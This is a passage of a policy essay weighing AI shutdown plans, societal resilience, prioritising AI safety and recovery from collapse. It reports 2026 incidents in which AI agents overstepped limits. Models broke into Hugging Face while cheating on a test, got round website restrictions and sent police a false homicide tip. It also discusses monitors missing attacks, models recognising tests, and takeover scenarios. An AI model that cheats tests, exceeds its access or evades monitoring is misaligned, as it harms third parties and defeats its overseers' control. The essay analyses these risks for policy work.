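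The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) were milder. Claude had worked around restrictions on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies, with minimal effect. In one case, described in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, but the police system marked it as spam.

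None of these meets Gruetzemacher's definition of loss of control, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. The responses match Class 0. OpenAI stopped the tests and delayed some training, and Anthropic temporarily paused some training and testing, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports. In May, Gruetzemacher gave a hypothetical example of a Class 0 incident in which an AI agent used unknown software flaws to spread malware, people caught and terminated it, and later tests took place somewhere more secure. The Hugging Face breach two months later was quite similar.

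These incidents could have become a catastrophe only if the models had kept running after their developers cut them off and had spread into systems that nobody could readily turn off. Anthropic says that Claude did not copy itself out or deliberately try to escape in its three July cases. The incidents show that AI agents can break into real organisations without anyone telling them to. They don't show that a lack of food would stop a government from shutting down a network, because nobody needed to ask a government to do so.

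### Whether the warning would come in time

The same incidents support the objection that a shutdown order would come too late. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using the internet without permission, but the company didn't begin stopping the tests until 19 July, after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. Anthropic took until late September to find the false police tip of 18 July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth break-in, from January, that the company found only in August. AISI did better, containing its incident within about an hour of discovering it and three days after the tests began.

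One of OpenAI's decisions counts especially against the argument about food and medicine. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity, and on-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop. Stopping it would not have endangered anyone's food supply. The staff seem to have misjudged the activity, and larger stockpiles can't correct that mistake.

Gruetzemacher's framework does not cover detection and verification, even though a Class 2 shutdown would require very high confidence that the threat was real, which he concedes may be hard to reach quickly. Monitoring has improved since the spring. Axios reports that OpenAI's responders must now pause suspicious activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, and OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. But when Anthropic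 tested its monitoring for a report on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, half of the 40 simulated attacks went undetected in all ten trials.

OpenAI's new rule suggests a better case for backups. A company can pause a test first and investigate afterwards because the pause disrupts little. A government could adopt the same rule for part of a national network only if it could tolerate false alarms, which backups would make easier. Backups can't detect an emergency, but they could let officials act on less certain evidence of one.

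### Adversaries and borders

A capable AI system could also plan around known measures. If a government published its shutdown plan, the system might spread to machines the plan didn't cover, or persuade the people responsible not to carry it out. Gruetzemacher hopes that good security engineering would leave such a system with only uncertain methods, such as persuasion, which would make a takeover harder to plan. This is less convincing if the system is vastly, rather than somewhat, more capable than people.

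Food stores have an advantage over containment measures because they don't have to be secret. An AI system gains little from knowing that a warehouse is full, and it can't remotely delete a paper ration book. It could still disrupt deliveries or spread false instructions, so local stocks and trusted ways of communicating would matter more than one large national reserve. Confidence in these backups might lead developers to take more risks, a form of moral hazard.

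Borders are a harder problem because, as Gruetzemacher acknowledges, no country could manage a widely distributed system without cooperation from others or violations of their sovereignty. The Australian Treasury's 2026 lecture *The economics of human extinction* explains why cooperation is difficult. Every country benefits when one reduces the risk of extinction, but the country that acts pays for it, so each has reason to hope that the others will act. An AI shutdown would create the same incentive. If twenty countries disconnected and one stayed online, that one would keep its economy running and might leave the AI somewhere to operate.

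Backups reduce what a government loses by disconnecting, and they protect its own population whatever its neighbours do, so governments have less reason to leave this kind of preparation to others. But American stockpiles wouldn't make China more willing to turn off its data centres, and poorer countries might be unable to build the same reserves.

### Resilience as a competitive advantage

States may have a selfish reason to prepare anyway. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience could decide which countries gain most from AI in the long run. The title refers to five races between countries: to develop the most advanced AI, spread it through the economy, dominate the global market for it, use it for military power and avoid a disaster. Reaching advanced AI first would bring continuing benefits, but accidents and misuse would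 bring continuing losses, and a country's overall gain is the difference between the two.

Jackson expects that this competition will always involve accidents. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another too quickly for people to step in. Companies are now adding AI agents to such systems. In a 2026 survey of companies using AI, only one in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

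Suppose country A adopts advanced AI two years before country B, and each then gains $100 billion a year from it. A loses $60 billion a year to AI incidents, but B, which has better backups and safer ways of using AI, loses only $30 billion. A is $80 billion ahead when B starts. B then narrows the gap by $30 billion a year and overtakes A in less than three years. The figures are invented, but they show how a country could lose the race to develop AI and still end up better off.

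The example works only if B can adopt the technology. If A used its lead to keep other countries behind, or if its AI improved so fast that B could never make up a two-year delay, B's smaller losses wouldn't save it. Jackson limits the claim to futures between radical abundance and extinction, in which accidents are frequent but each is much less severe than a national catastrophe. Within that range the argument is sensible, and the incidents of 2026 fit it better than they fit a rogue superintelligence scenario.

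Jackson's argument therefore justifies manual procedures and quick recovery more clearly than preparing for weeks without a network. A hospital that can work on paper is useful in both a brief AI failure and a long outage, but a company trying to limit its losses from ordinary AI failures has little reason to store a month of food for its city. Competition could also undo some of the benefit. If a government used its better protection to adopt AI even faster, it might become so dependent on AI that shutting it down was again too dangerous.

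## The view that AI-specific work must come first

The 2026 report *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* collected more than 200 essays on how people and societies might cope with AI. David Krueger (2026), a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, objected in his essay that this question assumed humans would still exist. He wrote that AI could surpass human intelligence across the board in roughly five years and might well drive humanity extinct, and that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct".

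Krueger wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI. For *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Henri Mattila interviewed him about it in April and June 2026. Under the ban, governments would get rid of giant AI data centres, recent AI chips and the techniques for making them, but people would keep their phones and laptops. Researchers would then have time to work out how to build advanced AI safely. Krueger thinks merely requiring a human to approve AI decisions would be worse, because governments would have to watch what everyone does on every computer. Mattila also worries about state power, and thinks anyone asking for such a ban must first show that an apocalypse is plausible.

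Krueger's remark about resilience, taken literally, also applies to cancer research. Food stores are useless only in futures where everyone dies. If the chance of extinction were 60 percent, a programme that would save a million lives if humanity survived would still save 400,000 on average. Anyone who argues that AI work must come first has to show that the same effort would achieve more if spent on AI.

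### What the argument needs

The full case for putting AI first has five premises:

1. AI could cause human extinction or permanently take control of the future away from people.
2. Most other disasters would leave survivors who could rebuild.
3. A hostile AI, unlike a drought, would adapt to people's defences.
4. There is little time left to act.
5. Few people can do the necessary work, so AI safety can't afford to lose any of them to collapse planning.

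The conclusion doesn't depend on all of these claims, but it holds only if AI is a much greater threat to humanity's whole future than other disasters are, and if the two kinds of work compete for the same people or money. If they don't compete, a country can do both. Whether AI adapts matters mainly for judging if collapse planning could protect people from AI itself. A short deadline doesn't necessarily favour AI-specific work, because a government can stockpile supplies faster than it can negotiate a treaty.

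The list also leaves out the premise that AI-specific work would reduce the danger. This is awkward for Krueger, who has a low opinion of much of that work.

### Who would survive

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND scientist Michael Vermeer describes how a team of three tried to show that AI could not conclusively threaten extinction. They considered what an AI could do with nuclear weapons, diseases and the climate. Firing all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species.

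But the team couldn't rule out extinction. A combination of pathogens could probably be almost 100 percent lethal, and a few hundred megatons of the most potent greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable. Neither could happen by accident. The AI would have to aim at extinction, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help it, hide what it was doing, and keep operating after society had collapsed.

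Vermeer sees the communities that would isolate themselves from a plague as a major obstacle for the AI. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI in permanent control would be in no hurry to reach them. It might not even need to find them. According to *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?*, an explainer from the AISafety.info project, a superintelligence that did not care about people could keep expanding its industry until factories and waste heat made Earth unfit for life.

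Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* is less pessimistic about survival. Keeping humans alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach, so an AI that cared about people even slightly might do it. Its rough guess is that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill about half of humanity on average, with a 25 percent chance of extinction. One commenter puts the chance that an AI would care even slightly at no more than 10 to 15 percent. But any survivors would still have lost control of their future, so the argument for putting AI first doesn't depend on everyone dying.

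The comparison with survivable disasters also lowers the priority of some AI problems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) says that humanity could probably survive even the catastrophes that people might cause with AI, such as police states built on mass surveillance. It considers AI systems that take power themselves a greater and less reversible danger. On this reasoning, work on surveillance or deepfakes should also come after work on superintelligence.

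### An opponent that adapts

An intelligent adversary, unlike a drought, might search for hidden supplies and the people relying on them. The scenario *AI 2027* describes an extreme case. In the ending where the United States races China, an AI secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030, then triggers the weapons with a chemical spray. Drones kill the few survivors, including "preppers in bunkers" and sailors on submarines.

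Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the AI 2027 scenario gives superhuman AI to only one side. He argues that killing everyone would be much harder if the defenders had it too. A commenter on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* replies that societies deal with murder by hunting down murderers, because giving everyone body armour wouldn't be feasible. On this view, people should make sure the most powerful AI systems are aligned, and could then tolerate some weaker, misaligned ones. Buterin's objection is reasonable while several AI systems are about equally capable, but it is much weaker if one is far ahead or if the defenders' own AI is misaligned.

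Cotton‐Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, offer a way to see what difference an adversary makes. They describe three layers of defence: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and staying resilient enough that it doesn't reach everyone. The chance of extinction is then

chance that prevention fails × chance that the response then fails × chance that resilience then fails.

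If each of the three layers fails one time in ten, the chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000. Halving the failure rate of any layer, including resilience, halves that chance. But an AI clever enough to defeat prevention is probably clever enough to defeat much of the rest. If the two later layers each fail nine times in ten against such an AI, the chance of extinction rises to about 8 percent. These numbers are invented to illustrate why backup food might help a lot against a plague but very little against a superintelligence.

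Resilience may still help in some AI emergencies. Gruetzemacher argues that it may keep a shutdown possible before an AI becomes unstoppable. The argument about adaptation is strongest for the period after people have lost to an AI.

### The work that might lose out

Supporters of AI-specific work mostly want more effort on alignment research, independent testing of models, rules for the leading developers, and an agreement between the United States and China. They think it is a problem if donors or capable people turn to collapse planning instead.

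Alignment remains unsolved. Krueger told Mattila that, after more than a decade of research, nobody has a plan that would solve it in any known amount of time, even with an infinite budget. Michelle Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, is more hopeful. Ten years ago, it seemed plausible that AI wouldn't understand human goals at all, but current models can often work out what someone wants from a short, vague request. However, a model can understand a goal without sharing it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were largely trying to cheat on a test, a goal that people can easily understand but hadn't asked the models to pursue.

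Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but can't show that it is safe. He had helped set up the British government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, and left in early 2024, partly because he thought its technical research and safety tests were inadequate. The institute's tests in July 2026 did catch an agent attacking real targets, so testing is useful for finding problems. But Krueger also points out that models may recognise a test and behave differently. A model might therefore pass only because it recognised the test.

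Rules and treaties depend more on politics. In May 2026, Hutchinson described the American federal government as unusually opposed to safety-focused AI legislation. Krueger thinks the leaders of the major powers should be talking around the clock about how each could trust the others not to build superintelligence in secret. Because so few suppliers can make the necessary chips, he rejects the argument that China will build it if America doesn't.

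His doubts affect what "AI-specific work" should mean. If alignment and testing can't be ready in time, moving a researcher from either one to collapse planning would harm AI preparation less than it first appears. Losing a diplomat who could negotiate a ban would harm it much more. Someone who trains neural networks also seldom has to choose between that and running a food reserve, but a foundation or a national security adviser may well have to choose between AI and collapse.

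Not all AI safety researchers see resilience as a distraction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes incident response and resilience among its priorities, particularly where prevention is difficult. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also covers resilience to AI-related shocks. Both focus mostly on particular threats, such as AI-enabled biological attacks, cyberattacks and faked media, so they offer stronger support for AI-specific resilience than for general planning for the end of industrial society.

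### When delay makes the world safer

A ban on superintelligence would carry its own risk, because it would delay any protection superintelligence could provide against other threats. Some people want superintelligence soon for this reason. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disagreements about AI risk, found five speakers who argued that superintelligence could remove threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases.

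*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes "state risks", such as asteroid strikes or nuclear war, which accumulate for as long as humanity remains vulnerable, from "step risks", which come with a single transition such as the creation of superintelligence. An aligned superintelligence might eliminate the other risks, but a misaligned one would itself be a catastrophe. Delaying superintelligence therefore tends to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with the other risks an aligned AI would remove.

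The comparison is easier to see one year at a time. Let *a* be the amount by which another year of alignment work reduces the risk from AI, and *r* the existential risk from everything else during that year. Waiting is safer if

*a* > *r*.

The paper's guess is that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that about 50 years of alignment research would bring this close to zero. The risk would therefore fall by about one percentage point a year, which is the value of *a*. The estimates for other risks come from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 per century from nuclear war, and the same from climate change. All the state risks together come to about 0.003 percentage points a year, some 300 times less than *a*, so waiting to build superintelligence looks much safer.

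Other new technologies make the answer less clear. The paper uses Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and other dangers from human activity to calculate a combined risk of about 8 percent this century, close to his 10 percent for AI. Spread evenly, that is 0.08 percentage points a year, and waiting is still clearly better. But the value of *a* is a guess. If a year of alignment work reduced the risk by only a tenth as much, 0.1 points, the benefit of waiting would nearly equal the added risk. An engineered pandemic might also become much more likely in a particular decade, and then even a short delay could be dangerous.

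This gives supporters of a ban a reason to care about other disasters, because the world would have to get through the delay without a superintelligence to help it. The paper recommends work on other existential risks partly because that work could make a longer delay safe. But *r* includes only existential catastrophes, so a collapse from which people recovered would not add to it directly. The calculation therefore gives a stronger reason to prevent engineered pandemics than to prepare for a long blackout.

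### Wars that leave survivors

The calculation is incomplete if a disaster that humanity survives makes a later one more likely. In a 2020 comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction", Carl Shulman agreed that current nuclear arsenals are very unlikely to kill everyone directly, but warned that future wars might combine much larger arsenals with biological weapons and drone swarms, which could reach survivors in bunkers.

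In February 2024, Vasco Grilo questioned the danger again in a post listed on the EA Forum's *Nuclear risk skepticism* page, concluding that donors who want to prevent extinction should fund work on AI instead of work on nuclear war. Shulman replied with a broader argument that counting only direct extinction misses most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons. He argued that a war could end international cooperation, destroy liberal democracies or lead a state to release a secret stock of biological weapons. If it wrecked the economies of NATO countries and their chip supply, China might dominate the world just as powerful AI arrived, which Shulman thought could greatly raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship.

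Grilo answered that anyone worried about permanent dictatorship would probably do better to work on that risk directly than through nuclear policy. This is a fair point about where additional money should go, but it doesn't reduce the indirect danger. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, supports Shulman on the general issue. It argues that a civilisation that avoids or copes well with lesser catastrophes will have more resources and coordinate better when a threat of extinction arrives.

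Shulman's argument gives only limited support to planning for collapse, because it applies mainly to preventing a nuclear war. He said that it applies less to limiting the damage in countries that aren't fighting, where food reserves could save many lives. He also said that really effective ways to reduce the chance of war are extremely scarce, and had favoured giving nuclear work unrelated to AI less than 1 percent of what he would give to AI. He disagreed with Grilo about the size of the danger but still gave AI much higher priority.

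His argument also creates a problem for a ban on superintelligence. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the website of the pro-ban book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that enforcing a ban might require military force, or even war if a country that refused to comply chose to escalate. A war between nuclear powers could destroy the cooperation on which the ban depends. Risking such a war might still be justified if superintelligence would otherwise almost certainly kill everyone, but it would be very hard to justify if the chance were only a few percent.

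### Less attention to extinction

Krueger's argument begins with extinction, but some of the people who once worried most about it now give it less attention. Hutchinson reports that many longtermists, who believe that the effects of our actions on the far future matter a great deal, have turned towards other dangers, especially the possibility that a few people use AI to gain extreme power. She suggests three reasons: alignment looks more promising than it did, AI has advanced gradually enough for ambitious people to plan how to control it, and American government is in a worse state than many had expected. She isn't sure the change is justified, because extinction has a clear permanent effect, while the effects of most other events fade over centuries. She also suspects that some longtermists, herself included, may partly be following fashion.

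The philosopher William MacAskill replied that AI safety is mostly about who will guide the future. He thinks that if AI took power from humanity, humans would more likely than not still exist after 2100. He also described a survey he ran at a February 2026 meeting on existential security, asking where a highly capable person should work. The 16 respondents ranked AI-enabled concentration of power first, misaligned, power-seeking AI second, and biological risks fifth. The nine options didn't include collapse or nuclear war, so respondents couldn't rank them. MacAskill warned that the sample was probably unrepresentative.

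The change weakens the claim that everything else is meaningless beside extinction, but it doesn't displace AI as the top priority. Longtermists who worry about concentrated power still have reason to work on AI, though perhaps more on checks against its owners than on alignment. MacAskill estimates that AI safety already gets 10 to 100 times as much money and skilled labour as this kind of work. The change also makes Shulman's objection harder to dismiss. If the worst outcomes include a permanent dictatorship, a nuclear war could help bring one about even if billions of people survived.

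## The view that resilience needs no collapse scenarios

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, want governments to invest heavily in resilience, but they don't want AI policy to start from catastrophe scenarios. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of many similar ones, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. There are no such records or precise models for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

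Narayanan and Kapoor are writing about superintelligence, but their argument also applies to a global collapse, which has never happened either. It works better against forecasts than scenarios, since a planner can work through a blackout without knowing how likely it is. Their other argument does apply to scenarios. A government that plans around an uncontrollable superintelligence will want very few people to control AI, and if superintelligence never arrives, the government will have concentrated power needlessly.

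### Slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant. They distinguish inventing an AI method from building products with it, and both from the slow changes people make to use those products well. AlphaZero, a chess program, learned the game in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, which would give institutions time to notice failures and correct them.

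This weakens the claim that little time remains to prepare, but it offers no protection against deliberate misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Their 2025 essay also excludes military AI.

Another problem is raised by the incidents of 2026, in one of which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected AI's risks to come mainly from deployment, and thought people would trust a system with consequential tasks only after it had proved itself on less important ones. But nobody had trusted these models with access to Hugging Face's servers, and slow adoption by customers would not have prevented the break-in.

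### Defences around the model

Most AI companies try to prevent misuse by training their models to refuse harmful requests. Narayanan and Kapoor think this can never be the main defence, because a model often lacks the context to determine what a request is for. A request for a persuasive email may not show whether the sender is advertising shoes or stealing passwords. Email filters, secure browsers and trained staff can stop the theft whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

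The two make the same argument about misaligned AI. A hospital that gives each program access only to the records it needs limits the damage from a criminal, a faulty program or an AI agent pursuing the wrong goal. To prevent biological attacks, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, since an attacker needs materials as well as information.

Kapoor and Narayanan contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences, export controls or bans on open models. They argue that controls on nuclear weapons work, at great cost, because a bomb requires enriched uranium. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI, and they estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best models. If one breakthrough made powerful models cheap to train, a country that had relied on restrictions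 would have little else to protect it.

Krueger thinks chip production is a bottleneck because so few companies can make advanced AI chips. The disagreement is partly about what the restrictions are for. Chip controls could plausibly delay the first superintelligence, which might need enormous data centres, but they are much less useful for containing a hacking ability that many laboratories can already reproduce. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that even a short delay could help defenders prepare, but only if they use it.

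Governments have so far done little of this preparation. Kapoor and Narayanan blame politics, since a president acting alone can restrict a handful of AI companies, whereas protecting thousands of schools, hospitals and power companies takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies. They do not expect the transition to be smooth by default.

### What changed by November 2026

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, and restated the position for a period of much faster progress. They describe two camps and want to stand between them. The first, which expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, includes many AI chief executives and, they say, some of the industry's strongest critics, who try to keep society safe mainly by slowing the technology.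 The second wants AI to fit existing professions and institutions, and often resists changes that would help people.

In medicine, for example, the first camp expects AI to cure nearly all diseases quickly. The second replies that clinical trials take years, no matter how fast AI finds new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials but ask whether computer simulations or better regulation could safely shorten them.

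They now expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. The 2025 essay gave several reasons why research might slow down, such as researchers crowding around popular ideas, and treated the pace of research as largely irrelevant to AI's effects on society. In the new essay, they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and the lab plans regular tests for early warning of it. In the first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat this as a lasting limit and intend to repeat the tests as models improve.

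They still claim that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. But slow organisations are also slow to install defences. If a hospital needs ten years to adopt AI, it may need just as long to replace its insecure computers, while attackers can use each new model on the day it appears. Fast research and slow institutions therefore make resilience more urgent and harder to achieve. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

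### Measuring resilience without a doomsday story

A government that wants to become more resilient needs some way to tell whether it is succeeding. The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, which Gandhi and colleagues published in 2025, borrows methods that researchers developed for natural disasters and infrastructure failures. An assessor can't directly measure a country's vulnerability, meaning the background conditions that make it more susceptible to harm, or its capacities to cope and adapt, and so chooses indicators that stand in for them. Gandhi and colleagues suggest indicators for two kinds of attack, including these:

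| | Cyberattack | Chemical or biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services, past attacks | Population health, ordinary hospital capacity |
| Coping capacity | Incident response, number of security specialists | Emergency plans, specially trained medics |
| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists, protection of infrastructure | Screening of DNA orders, long-term health planning |

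National income, quality of government and political stability count towards vulnerability to both. Some of the indirect measures are crude. For example, an assessor might estimate a country's number of security specialists by counting its users of GitHub, a website where programmers share code, though most programmers aren't security specialists.

Gandhi and colleagues tried this approach on Australia. For biological attacks, they could use an existing international index of health security, which publishes scores detailed enough to show particular weaknesses. The trial suggested that Australia should screen purchases of dangerous materials and train more people to respond. They found no cybersecurity index with equally useful details, but other public data pointed to gaps in the cybersecurity workforce and in how well government bodies followed good practice. They didn't attempt an overall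 score, which would have required deciding how far trained medics make up for weak cybersecurity in government.

Australia could act on these findings without imagining its own collapse. But the framework still relies on some scenarios because, as Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge, choosing indicators means hypothesising how a harm would come about. A stockpile of antibiotics, for example, is a good indicator only if the attacker uses bacteria. Gandhi and colleagues considered including loss of control but left it out because existing definitions were too undeveloped to measure a society's readiness for it. The framework therefore can't yet assess readiness for the kind of emergency that Gruetzemacher wants countries to survive.

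*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, August 2026) adapts the framework to companies that deploy AI agents, and assesses how a company affects everyone else's resilience. A company adds to society's vulnerability when its agents spread widely, especially into critical infrastructure, because more people suffer if the agents fail. It adds to coping capacity by giving customers monitoring tools and help during an incident, and to adaptive capacity by searching for failures in advance, reporting them openly and limiting risky uses.

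Simons and colleagues tried the method on Microsoft's public documents. Using public documents makes the assessment easy to repeat, but such documents are better evidence of what a company promises than of what it does. Simons and colleagues also warn that technology companies use the word "resilience" when arguing against regulation, and that talk of resilience can shift responsibility onto the people who have to live with the technology.

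The paper argues that resilience doesn't require a list of every possible failure, because resilient people can recover from surprises that nobody specified. Yet it also defines resilience relative to a particular threat, and its choice of indicators depended on first describing the risks of AI agents. Both claims can be true. For example, a hospital's backup records are useful after many unforeseen failures, but someone still has to work out which failures would also destroy the backups.

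### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

A wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks soon tested these ideas. The attackers used programs such as ARTEX and Cairn, which use groups of AI agents to search networks for weaknesses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the programs began as legitimate tools for testing security, but criminals combined them with open models or with illegally resold access to commercial models. One security company counted 8,105 computers running such tools.

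In a post titled *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* on 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen (CyberScoop, "UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks", November 2026). The attackers were mostly finding default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems. An earlier NCSC forecast had predicted much the same pattern, with AI increasing the volume and impact of attacks up to 2027 by improving existing techniques.

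This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The defences that stop human hackers also stopped most of what the agents tried, or would have stopped it if organisations had used them, and no one needs a collapse scenario to know that default passwords are unsafe. Older figures support this too. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that, in the year to August 2026, 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account.

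However, organisations had known about these weaknesses for years without fixing them. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, complained in ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* that people had got away with "doing tech on the cheap" for decades. Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review* describes his speech launching the agency's annual review, in which he asked leaders to imagine having to explain empty shelves and lights that wouldn't come on. He used a small collapse scenario to persuade people to pay for ordinary security.

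The agency could also judge only the attacks it had seen. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) explains that these tools currently favour speed over stealth. This makes their attacks easier to notice, but the speed is itself a problem. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems says that an alert can arrive in seconds, while deciding to take an important system offline still takes an hour. He wants organisations to remove every connection and feature they don't need, because agents are cheap enough to search even small, obscure organisations thoroughly.

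Narayanan and Kapoor hope that AI will help defenders at least as much as attackers, because defenders can examine their own systems from the inside. Automated bug-finding tools have helped defenders in this way for years. But according to its description, the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* warns that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that an attacker loses little if an agent crashes a server by mistake, while a hospital might lose a great deal.

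Familiar weaknesses can't explain a result from December. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports a test in which the AI Security Institute built a well-defended simulated company network and deliberately left no way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in during every completed run, whereas an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

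OpenAI's safeguards were off for the test, and the NCSC cautions that it doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. The agency's advice is familiar but more demanding than before. Organisations should now fix weaknesses within hours instead of days, disconnect old systems they can't protect, and be able to keep critical services running while they isolate and repair the rest. If open models are only months behind, criminals may have similar abilities before many organisations have made even basic security changes.

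### Rare disasters and policies for many futures

Measures designed for familiar harms may fail in the rare disasters that matter most. The NCSC's statement that good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks is about their number, not the damage they cause. Suppose 100 cyberattacks hit a country. Ninety-nine cost £10 million each, and one disables the power grid and costs £10 billion. Security that stopped only the 99 smaller attacks would prevent 99 percent of the attacks but only 9 percent of the damage.

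The invented example is a little unfair, because the attack on the grid might also begin with a stolen password. Extreme harm doesn't always need an unusual cause. But some defences work only while a disaster is small. A hospital that plans to send patients to neighbouring hospitals can cope with an attack on itself, but not with one that hits every hospital in the region at once. Planners won't see this weakness in past incidents if each involved only one hospital at a time.

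Narayanan and Kapoor reply that policymakers should choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, technical expertise in government and a free press should be useful whether AI develops slowly or becomes superintelligent. A government can adopt them without deciding which future is coming, so it avoids basing its whole plan on the wrong disaster.

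This is a good way to choose kinds of preparation, but it doesn't determine how much of each is needed. Offline patient records are useful in almost any future. A hospital expecting ordinary ransomware might prepare to work from them for three days, whereas one that took an emergency network shutdown seriously might prepare for three weeks. Planners still have to choose a scenario. It could be a severe regional outage rather than the end of industrial society, but a scenario based only on past incidents would probably be too mild.

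Some resilience policies help in one future and do harm in another. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open models and competition between AI companies because these spread power and give defenders better tools, but they admit that both could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing such policies cautiously and being ready to change them. A government can change its competition rules later, but it can't recall an open model that people have already downloaded, so it has to consider the possibility of superintelligence before the model is released.

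## Whether recovery from a collapse would make AI safer or more dangerous

If a nuclear war destroyed the world's chip factories next year, nobody could build a superintelligence for a long time. People who assume that society would rebuild disagree about whether the delay would help. Some think it would, because survivors would have longer to prepare. Others expect the survivors' descendants to build the same technology in a poorer and more violent world, with less idea of how to control it.

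### Whether survivors would rebuild

William MacAskill puts the chance that civilisation would eventually regain today's level of technology at well over 95 percent, even after a catastrophe that killed 99.9 percent of humanity and left 8 million people alive.

He draws on research by Luisa Rodriguez, who asked in 2020 whether a collapse would lead fairly directly to extinction. She expects survivors to live at first on supplies left in shops and warehouses, which might last between a year and a decade, long enough for people to learn to farm and fish. She considers extinction exceedingly unlikely if half of humanity died and the roads and power lines stayed intact, and still fairly unlikely if 99.99 percent died and a severe nuclear winter followed. She thinks the population would have to fall to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 before extinction became more likely than not.

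Much of this confidence comes from the survivors being scattered. Suppose 8 million people live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is about 1 in 3,000. With eight groups of a million at the same risk, the chance would be 92 percent, though Rodriguez doesn't find it plausible that a group that large would be so likely to die out. A long winter or a disease that struck many groups at once would make their fates less independent, so the chance of losing all 800 would be higher than 1 in 3,000.

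Surviving is also much easier than rebuilding computers. In a draft posted in 2022, Rodriguez's best guess was that full recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic guess was 1,000 to 33,000. Farming began separately in several regions after the last ice age, so she expects people to reinvent it wherever the climate allows. Industry is harder to judge because the industrial revolution happened only once. China under the Song dynasty had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery some 900 years ago, and historians disagree about whether it narrowly missed industrialising or lacked something essential. Survivors would find fewer easily reached natural resources, but they would have books, scrap and old engines to copy.

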